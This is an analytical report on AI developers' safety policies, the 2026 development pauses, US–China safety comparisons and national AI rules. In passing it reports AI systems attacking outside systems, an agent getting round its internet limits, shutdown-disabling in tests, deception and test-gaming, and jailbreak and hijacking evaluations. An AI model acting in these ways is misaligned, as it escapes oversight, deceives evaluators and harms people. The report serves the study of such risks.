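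The boundary between L1 and L2 would normally only rise, because published weights stay available. The boundary between L2 and L3 can also rise as closed models improve, but this matters less for safety because DeepSeek must compare both L2 and L3 models with the red lines. The weak point is L1, where DeepSeek can skip that comparison because a more dangerous model is already available.

There is a good argument for treating such a model leniently. A criminal who can download a model that scores 75 gains very little when DeepSeek publishes one that scores 70. If DeepSeek holds its model back, honest users lose a cheap tool while the criminal uses the other one. Comparing a model with existing ones is also easier than estimating how many people it might help to harm. 智东西, for example, lists measuring a safety margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

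Small additions to risk can add up. Suppose an amateur using the best downloadable model has a 5% chance of carrying out a serious cyberattack, and each new open model raises this by half a percentage point. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the chance has doubled to 10%. DeepSeek's requirement to record the cumulative effect is sensible, but it would be more useful if the company had also said how large an effect would stop a release.

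A model with a lower test score may also add new dangers. It might run on a cheaper computer, be easier to retrain or succeed at an attack where the stronger model fails. If developers all use one another as reference points, one careless release could lower the standard for the rest. OpenAI's clause has the same problem, but OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, while in DeepSeek's system the tier changes automatically.

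Under the system, one company's caution can also make another more cautious. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced plans to reduce the cyberattack skills of their advanced models before publishing the weights. If they do, the strongest open-weight model will be less dangerous, and DeepSeek's models will reach L2 sooner. American companies have a similar effect when they withhold a model, because DeepSeek compares its models with closed models that customers can use.

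DeepSeek could keep most of the advantages by checking every model, including those in L1, against the red lines and using the tiers only to decide how much extra work to do. A rival's release would then save DeepSeek some work, but DeepSeek could not use it to justify a model that was too dangerous by a fixed standard.

### The pauses of 2026

The leading developers voluntarily delayed their best models in the second half of 2026, which shows that competitive pressure does not always prevail. The table lists the main cases.

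| When | Company | What it delayed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it planned to release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | A breach of another company's systems, and signs that the Astra model had critical cyberattack skills |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Several security incidents |
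| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next frontier model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in which one of its unreleased models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Separately, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyberattack skills in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Fortune (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety.

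OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Outsiders can't check these costs, but a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less expensive measures.

The delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI first warned about the model on 7 August, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, no more than five weeks after the first warning. That might have been long enough to build the required safeguards, or competition might have kept the delay short.

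The September pause followed further incidents. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, describes an AI agent that got around limits on its internet access during training and used a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Users probably waited an extra month or so, but OpenAI gave up a finished model it could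 have sold.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company needed time to protect its model weights and improve alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company moved more than 100 technical staff to this work from developing more capable models. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted the internal use of one. Smaller research projects continued.

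### Why the companies held back

OpenAI's safety framework probably had some effect in August, because the company did roughly what it required. But OpenAI began rewriting the framework at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to update it. Whether the new version is stricter will be a better test of competitive pressure than the decision to rewrite the old one.

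Anthropic is a stranger case because it weakened its promise to delay training, then delayed training nine months later. This suggests that a formal pledge isn't always necessary for a delay. The delay also fits the condition Anthropic kept in its weakened promise, because the company had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' index that November and could reasonably consider itself the leader.

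Reputation is a plausible motive for both companies. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach. Anthropic said it had had no such incident, but it had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days earlier, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Public shareholders have more to lose from a disaster, though they may also dislike delays. The money made a six-week delay easier to afford. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety policies as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position.

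That strategy would not explain all of Anthropic's behaviour. In a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Amodei thought the delay had real commercial consequences but had shaped the company's culture. The founders' beliefs may therefore explain part of Anthropic's behaviour, but the episode also shows that one company's restraint can achieve little if a rival is nearly ready to release its own model.

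Employees were pressing for caution too. More than 1,300 people at AI laboratories signed a statement calling for a slower pace, according to SmarterX. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's change of mood to resignations and warnings from former researchers. Researchers are hard to replace, so a developer that ignores them could lose more time than it saves. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A developer gives up less by stopping a training run when it can use the chips to serve customers.

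The government may also have influenced the companies. It had ordered the suspension of an Anthropic model in June, and either company might have preferred to slow down on its own terms. Both now want binding rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still credits competition with driving progress, but 凤凰网科技 reports that the company's leaders also want common standards so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. They would have less need for such standards if they felt no competitive pressure.

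The most likely explanation combines several of these. A serious incident or a troubling test made a delay easier to justify, staff and public opinion made the problem harder to ignore, and the companies had enough money to wait. Rivalry seems to have done more to shorten the delays than to prevent them. This explanation fits OpenAI best. For Anthropic, it relies more on Amodei's own account of the reasons for the decision.

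### Which dates would help

To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to know when training ended, when each test began and finished, and when the model came out. They would also need to know when outside testers got access and whether those testers had the final version. Developers rarely publish all of this. Government testing centres and independent evaluators have some of the dates and could release them once they are no longer commercially sensitive.

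Researchers could check whether developers finish tests already under way sooner when a rival unexpectedly launches a strong model. For example, a developer that normally spends 60 days on such tests might finish in 40 after a rival's launch. If this happened repeatedly, and similar tests took the usual time when no rival launched a model, competition would probably be the cause. A single case could just mean that the developer's model was easy to test.

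Testing time alone would not show whether the tests got worse. Hill and Stein could measure the quality of a protein structure. An AI study would need a similar measure, such as the number of serious faults that appear after release and that longer testing would probably have found. Researchers should count these faults relative to how much a system is used, and record which tests developers ran and how long they took.

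Records of cancelled and delayed models would help distinguish companies' motives for holding models back. A company that delays only after public incidents is probably protecting its reputation. One that also holds back models because of private test results has some other reason. GPT-6.1 Astra looks like such a case, though it came after months of bad publicity for OpenAI.

In January, Anthropic will decide whether to start training or extend its delay, which Amodei has promised to do if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic extends the delay even though a rival has launched a better model, that would be strong evidence that a company can stay cautious under competitive pressure. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will need to see what it achieved in the six weeks to know whether it finished the work or ran out of patience.

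## Do safety practices differ more by country or by company?

American AI developers publish much more about safety than Chinese ones, but two American developers typically differ from each other about as much as the two countries' averages do. The most complete comparison covers only nine companies and relies mainly on what they chose to disclose. Tests of the models themselves show a less consistent difference between the countries.

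### Nine companies and their scores

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside reviewers graded the areas they knew best, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

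| Company | Country | Founded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2021 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2015 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2010 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 2004 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 2019 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 2009 | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 2023 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 2023 | 0.33 |

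The American average is 1.78, counting Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it, and the Chinese average is 0.74. That gap of 1.04 is roughly the difference between a C- and a D-. Counting Google DeepMind as British would lower the American average to 1.73.

The American scores range from 2.66 down to 0.65, a spread of 2.01, nearly twice the gap between the countries. A spread depends only on the two most extreme companies, so the average difference between pairs is a fairer comparison. Two American companies differ by 1.00 on average, and two Chinese companies by 0.27. Knowing that a developer is Chinese therefore helps predict its score fairly well, and much better than knowing that it is American.

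### How much of the variance is national

Differences between countries account for about 53% of the variance in the companies' scores, and differences between companies in the same country account for the other 47%. Nearly all of that 47% comes from the five American companies. The squared distances of the companies' scores from the overall average of 1.27 add up to 5.72. If every company had exactly its own country's average score, they would add up to 3.05, or about 53% as much.

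The 53% figure probably overstates the importance of nationality. Mistral is the only European company, so it can't differ from its own region's average, and all of its difference from the other companies counts as national. Without Mistral, the national share is 43%. Country labels also explain some variance by chance. If they were shuffled randomly among the companies, they would still explain an average of 25% of the variance with Mistral and 14% without it.

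Nine companies are too few to prove much either way. There are 56 ways to label three of the eight American and Chinese scores as Chinese, and five of them produce a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. So if nationality had nothing to do with the scores, a gap this large would still appear about 9% of the time. That is suggestive, but most researchers would want stronger evidence.

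The institute chose the nine companies for the strength of their models, their continuing investment and their region, so they are not a random sample. It left out ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Tencent, and high scores for two of those three could raise the Chinese average a lot. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

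Changes over time give some support to the view that safety practices differ more by company than by country. Between the winter and summer editions of the Future of Life Institute's rankings, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both are American. In December 2025 the institute had already found a substantial gap between the top three companies and the next group, which included two American and three Chinese companies.

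### Most of the gap is in what companies disclose

The difference between the countries varies greatly by area. The averages below are approximate because the institute publishes only letter grades for each area, and an F can stand for a score somewhat above zero.

| Area of the index | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
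| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The two countries score almost the same on current harms, the area that comes closest to measuring how models behave. Four of its nine indicators are safety benchmark results. Reviewers thought Alibaba did better on these than they had expected, while DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the other companies.

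But the near-tie doesn't show that American and Chinese models are equally safe. The area also covers incidents and military use, which lowered some American grades. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. They also considered lawsuits that blame OpenAI's and Google's products for deaths. American companies may look worse here partly because American courts and newspapers examine them more closely.

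In risk assessment, all three Chinese companies got an F because reviewers found almost nothing to assess. A company that tested carefully but published nothing could get the same grade. The institute acknowledges this problem, and it also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It tried to fill some of the gaps with a survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply, which left Z.ai as the only Chinese company that did.

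Disclosure can also lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only company to explain how external testing of its models related to their internal use, and it said that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Reviewers criticised this, but a company that did the same without disclosing it would have avoided the criticism.

Published policies are also weak evidence of how developers behave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these policies against detailed criteria. One developer listed several public tests that could give early warning of danger, but scored 0% on a criterion for numerical thresholds. This is a fair criticism of the document, but a developer that publishes precise thresholds may still ignore them. The index's reviewers found that xAI had published a framework with some useful thresholds but had no procedure linking a breach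 to a decision about release.

None of the nine companies had run trials measuring how much its chosen flagship model helped people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. The index predates the stricter release policies at MiniMax and DeepSeek that Ma (2026) describes in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

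### Safety results for 857 Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety test results for 857 model releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 releases (3.6%) had a published result for that specific model, and nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch.

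The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though developers could have tested those models privately. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure that the firm could not match to a test result. Where results existed, about seven in ten were published after launch, too late for anyone deciding whether to download the model on the first day.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they count every release equally. A developer that publishes thorough tests of one flagship model and nothing about nine small variants would score 10%. The percentages also include releases going back to 2021, when system cards were rare everywhere. A figure for each developer's best model in 2026 would be more useful.

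Nobody seems to have published an equivalent count for American developers. Their rate would probably be higher than 3.6%, because the leading American companies publish cards for most of their flagship models, though some cards from OpenAI and Google were missing or late in 2025. How much higher is unclear, especially if the count included all the small open models that American companies release. The SemiAnalysis figures therefore show that Chinese developers disclose very little, but not how much the two countries differ.

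### How the models behave

Tests of finished models avoid some of these problems because the evaluator doesn't depend on what the developer publishes. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covered safeguards as well as capability. Z.ai, the developer, had published no results on the model's cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks that CAISI gave it. It did so even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, which they had chosen as the most effective of 30 public ones for each model. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software step by step without an openly malicious purpose. Its safeguards seemed to respond more to how a request sounded than to what the work could be used to do.

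GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the American ones, and in more detail. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so jailbreaking would have been of limited use to an attacker.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document for an AI agent to follow. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

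Disclosure is a poor substitute for tests. GLM-5.2's refusals and resistance to hijacking suggest that Z.ai had done some safety work, though not enough to match the American models on biology. Someone who looked only at the company's published safety results would have concluded that it had done none.

The Chinese consultancy Concordia AI also tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its first results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, cover the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. The cyberattack, biology and chemistry risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell.

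The largest increases in risk came from one American and one Chinese company. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. Concordia AI also tested models against 31 kinds of jailbreak. Only 40% scored above 80 out of 100, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. A developer's practices seem to explain these results better than its country does, although the two companies that performed best are both American.

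Concordia AI's report in May 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Another Chinese set of tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), developed at research institutes in Beijing, suggests large differences between American companies. According to Intelligibberish's summary of the results, *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), jailbreaks almost never worked on Claude models but worked at least 30% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Without jailbreaks, Llama 4 Maverick had refused nearly everything. Claude models also had serious weaknesses, including high failure rates in tests of how they behave as agents.

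### What Chinese evaluators find at home

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry, tested 15 open coding models in 2025. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

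AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that non-experts who asked for attack code in ordinary language got working code in 32.7% of attempts. Without any changes, 9.5% of the models' outputs could have caused real harm. The models resisted fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. When testers gave them existing code and asked for a malicious version, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

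These are serious weaknesses, but CAICT tested no American models in this group, so the results can't show whether Chinese models are worse. It also left most of the results anonymous, which prevents comparisons between the three companies. CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 tests and promised certificates, so developers that expect to do badly may not take part.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, was more open about which model it tested. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was near, but in only 2% when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. It also did better than earlier DeepSeek models in several tests, including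 some involving blackmail. DeepSeek had no published safety framework at the time, so this is another sign of safety work that a reader of company policies would have missed.

Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise a test, so it might behave differently in normal use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. This also affects comparisons between countries. If American models were better at recognising tests in 2025, some of their lead in safety that year may have come from behaving more safely in tests than in normal use.

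### Possible bias

Half of the ten information-sharing indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index depend on whether a company takes part in particular initiatives: reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code of practice, making the safety commitments from the Seoul summit, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. China is not in the G7, and a company with few European customers has little reason to sign a European code. These indicators probably lower Chinese companies' scores for reasons that have little to do with testing.

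The institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by American and European customs. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and co-wrote *ForesightSafety Bench*. The ratings could even favor some Chinese companies, since the institute says those of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect China's regulations, not the companies' own leadership on safety.

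A deeper problem is that people in the two countries often mean different things by safety. CAICT found that foreign tests tend to focus on the most extreme risks and on malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values. A Chinese developer may work hard to block banned political content and get no credit for it in the index. Stanford researchers who studied open models found "some evidence" that Chinese developers may pay less attention than American ones to what is usually called AI safety, according to The Decoder.

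CAISI has a more obvious conflict of interest because it works for the US government and tests the products of a rival country. Several of its tests are private, so Z.ai can't repeat them, though keeping them private also stops developers from training their models on the questions. Still, CAISI reported results that favoured Z.ai, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models. Findings that go against an evaluator's national interest deserve extra weight, and they also include Concordia AI's good results for GPT and Claude and Fangcun's criticism of DeepSeek.

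The design of CAISI's safeguard tests is a bigger concern than CAISI's motives. It ran the American models with all the protections that ordinary customers encounter, including separate filters that block dangerous requests. It ran the Chinese models on its own computers without added filters, and it did not test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run themselves. The Chinese setup is a reasonable test of what someone could do with downloaded weights, and if anything it understates the danger, because users can also remove an open model's safeguards. But CAISI was comparing complete American products with Chinese models alone, so some of the gap on biology may come from the filters.

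### Age, money, founders and open weights

The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores, and each comes from a different region. Separating them from the six older companies accounts for 49% of the variance in scores, almost as much as dividing all nine by country. Young companies may not have had time to build safety teams or write policies, but Anthropic is two years younger than Z.ai and scored three times as high. Someone who looks for a dividing line after seeing the scores will also usually find one that fits.

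Wealth alone does not explain the scores. Meta and Alibaba are among the richest technology companies in the world, and neither scored well. Money may still be necessary, because thorough testing is expensive and the three highest scorers can all afford it. Those three companies also make the most capable models, so they have more dangerous abilities to test for.

Founders probably matter in some cases. Anthropic's founders cared about safety from the beginning, and their company has the highest score. A founder's concern about AI is not enough, though. Elon Musk has warned about its dangers for years, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which he founded.

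Open weights are the hardest of these explanations to separate from nationality. The Decoder reports that 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open model on Arena. Mistral made the only open model in the top 25 that came from outside China. The leading open models and the leading Chinese models are therefore nearly the same group. Some of the index's indicators are also difficult for any open developer to satisfy, such as whether a company can prevent users from removing safeguards by training the model further.

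Openness, youth or both could matter more than being Chinese, because Mistral shares those features with DeepSeek and scored even lower. Mistral also operates under the EU's AI Act, so strong rules at home had not yet produced a high score. However, Mistral is only one company, and its leaders have often played down extreme risks. Concordia AI's results are evidence against openness mattering much overall, since open and closed models were broadly similar in safety except in biology, where the open ones scored notably lower. The clearest difference CAISI found between GLM-5.2 and the American models was also in biology, so openness may explain some of that difference.

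A company's home country seems to explain the lack of published information from Chinese companies fairly well. It explains much less about how models behave, since GPT, Claude, Grok and Llama all come from American companies, yet GPT and Claude do well while Grok and Llama often don't.

### Fairer comparisons

Evaluators could separate nationality from openness by testing open and closed models from both the United States and China under the same conditions. ByteDance's closed models would be useful to include because most of the evidence on Chinese safeguards comes from open models. Evaluators would run all the open models without extra filters, then test each developer's own service with its normal protections on. If American open models answered dangerous biology questions as readily as Chinese open models, openness would be the better explanation. If Chinese services still answered far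 more of these questions than American services with their protections on, the national difference would look real.

Researchers could easily produce a matching count of American test results. For both countries, they could check whether each developer's most capable release each year had safety results at launch. This would keep hundreds of small variants from distorting the count.

Finding out what developers do is harder, because someone independent has to see their internal records. Auditors could compare the tests each company ran with the tests it published, and check whether a bad result had ever delayed a release. If Chinese companies run many tests they never publish, better disclosure rules would close much of the apparent gap, but if their records are as thin as their public reports, they deserve their low scores for risk assessment. Auditing about ten companies from each country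 would give a much more reliable answer than the index's sample of five and three.

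## Do national rules change what developers do?

Rules have changed what AI developers publish and have sometimes delayed a release, but there is little evidence that they have changed how developers test for dangerous capabilities. Most of the laws are new. Developers that sell worldwide are subject to several of them at once, so it is hard to trace a change in their behaviour to one government.

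### What the laws require

| Law | Who it covers | Before or at release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules, since August 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing, for services that could sway public opinion | Remove illegal content and label AI-made material |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; risk tests for the largest models | For the largest models, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
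| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of very large models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same documents | Report serious incidents within 72 hours |

Of these four systems, only China's works like an approval process, and its tests mostly concern content. The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Its 2024 predecessor called for at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse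 at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, so a developer could not pass by making it refuse everything.

The EU's strictest duties apply to models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers must test for serious risks and reduce them. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice from July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. The European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months, but it left the start date for general-purpose models unchanged.

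A threshold based on computing power can miss an efficient model. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. It would reach that threshold at about 42 trillion tokens, and California's, which is ten times as high, at more than 400 trillion. Yet CAISI found that this model matched a leading American one from February 2026 in cyberattack skills. The Commission can add a model below the EU threshold to the strict category on other grounds, but this does not happen automatically.

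### China's framework and its missing law

China has no general AI law. In September 2026 its main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, guidance that covers much more than content. The committee warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or take permissions nobody gave them, and it describes models that disabled shutdown scripts or broke out of a test to attack real systems. It also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

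The committee sees weaknesses in both open and closed models and notes that outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards. It still calls innovation the first priority and recommends "sandboxes", in which companies try new products under supervision.

In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is guidance, but regulators can use it to assess companies. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that companies helped to draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator. Those companies may therefore have known what it would contain before September.

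Some Chinese rules on AI research are binding. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes measures from April 2026 that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Officials had planned to require a committee only "where conditions permit" but dropped that exception. The requirement may help explain why DeepSeek's new risk policy relies on an ethics committee.

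Three groups of Chinese scholars have each drafted a general AI law. The shortest draft, from Nanjing University, is 13 pages long and would leave the details to later regulations. In April, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for such a law and that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The planning commission promised to speed up the legislation in July, according to TMTPost, and again in November, according to Caixin.

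### Washington's unwritten rules

In the summer of 2026, the US federal government did more to control individual models than either state law did, though Congress had passed no licensing law. This effort began in June with Executive Order 14409. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

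The administration says this is voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, and argues that the president could not have required licences without authority from Congress.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, which probably explains why Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July.

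Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a jailbreak Amazon had found, and criticises the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Outsiders therefore had no standard for judging whether the models were safer when they came back.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says it did so under pressure from the administration.

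The government reportedly finished the early-access framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems right about the incentives, since a company that has watched a rival lose its best models for 19 days has good reason to agree to a request for early access. But an ordinary licence has published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, so a company knows what it must do to pass. This system gives the government much of the same power, but developers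 learn little from it about which tests to run.

### Did legal deadlines improve safety frameworks?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any law required one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by February 2025. The many frameworks published in 2025 therefore had at least two causes, this voluntary promise and upcoming legal requirements in Europe and California.

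The best evidence that the EU law changed what developers do comes from xAI, which had been slow to publish safety information voluntarily. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, then published one on 20 August, along with a final version of its safety framework. This was less than three weeks after the EU duties began. Public criticism may also have played a part, and this is only one company.

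The leading companies responded partly by writing separate legal documents. Anthropic published one for California in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. Two months after publishing its California document, Anthropic weakened its voluntary promise to pause training. The company gave other reasons for the change, but the change illustrates a limit of disclosure laws, which can require a company to publish a policy without requiring that policy to be strict.

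California's SB 53 may encourage vague promises. It requires a large developer to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promises ten precise tests can break the law by skipping one, so promising only "appropriate testing" is legally safer. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

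In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Before SB 53, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise, not of breaking the law.

### Why Mistral comes last under the broadest law

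Mistral, the only European company in the Future of Life Institute's index, has the lowest score. The AI Act can't explain why Mistral scores lower than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because it imposes the same duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

Signing the code of practice doesn't explain the scores either. Mistral signed the whole code, as did the three highest scorers. Meta refused to sign and came fourth, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and came seventh.

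The index also measures something different from what the law requires. Companies that sign the code send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and only sometimes have to publish a summary. Mistral could give regulators a long report and still look careless to reviewers who rely on public documents. The reviewers also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could impose fines.

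Mistral's limited funds and its leaders' scepticism about extreme risks probably affect what it does more than the law does. The company also influenced the rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect young European developers. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined dozens of other business leaders in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. A government that wants a national champion may be reluctant to burden it, so a region with only one leading developer could end up with weaker rules.

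By mid-2027, the Commission will have had the power to fine Mistral for a year. If Mistral is publishing much more by then, late enforcement would be a good explanation for its low score. If it isn't, the Act may be producing reports that only officials can read, or it may be having little effect on Mistral.

### What China's content rules did

China's rules delayed the public release of its first chatbots. Baidu introduced Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Part of the delay came from uncertainty, because the government did not yet have a procedure for releasing chatbots to the public when Baidu introduced its product.

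The delay could have been longer. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that officials first drafted a rule requiring all training data to comply with China's information controls. This would have set companies back by months, because early Chinese models learned partly from foreign websites full of material that China censors. In 2026, officials also softened their rules for AI companions. AI Safety in China reports that they had planned to require companies to have a person take over a conversation if a user seemed suicidal, but settled for "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. However, they made the rules for children stricter.

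Filing seems to cause little delay now for established developers such as Z.ai, which released four new models in eight months. A young company filing for the first time probably loses more time than Alibaba does.

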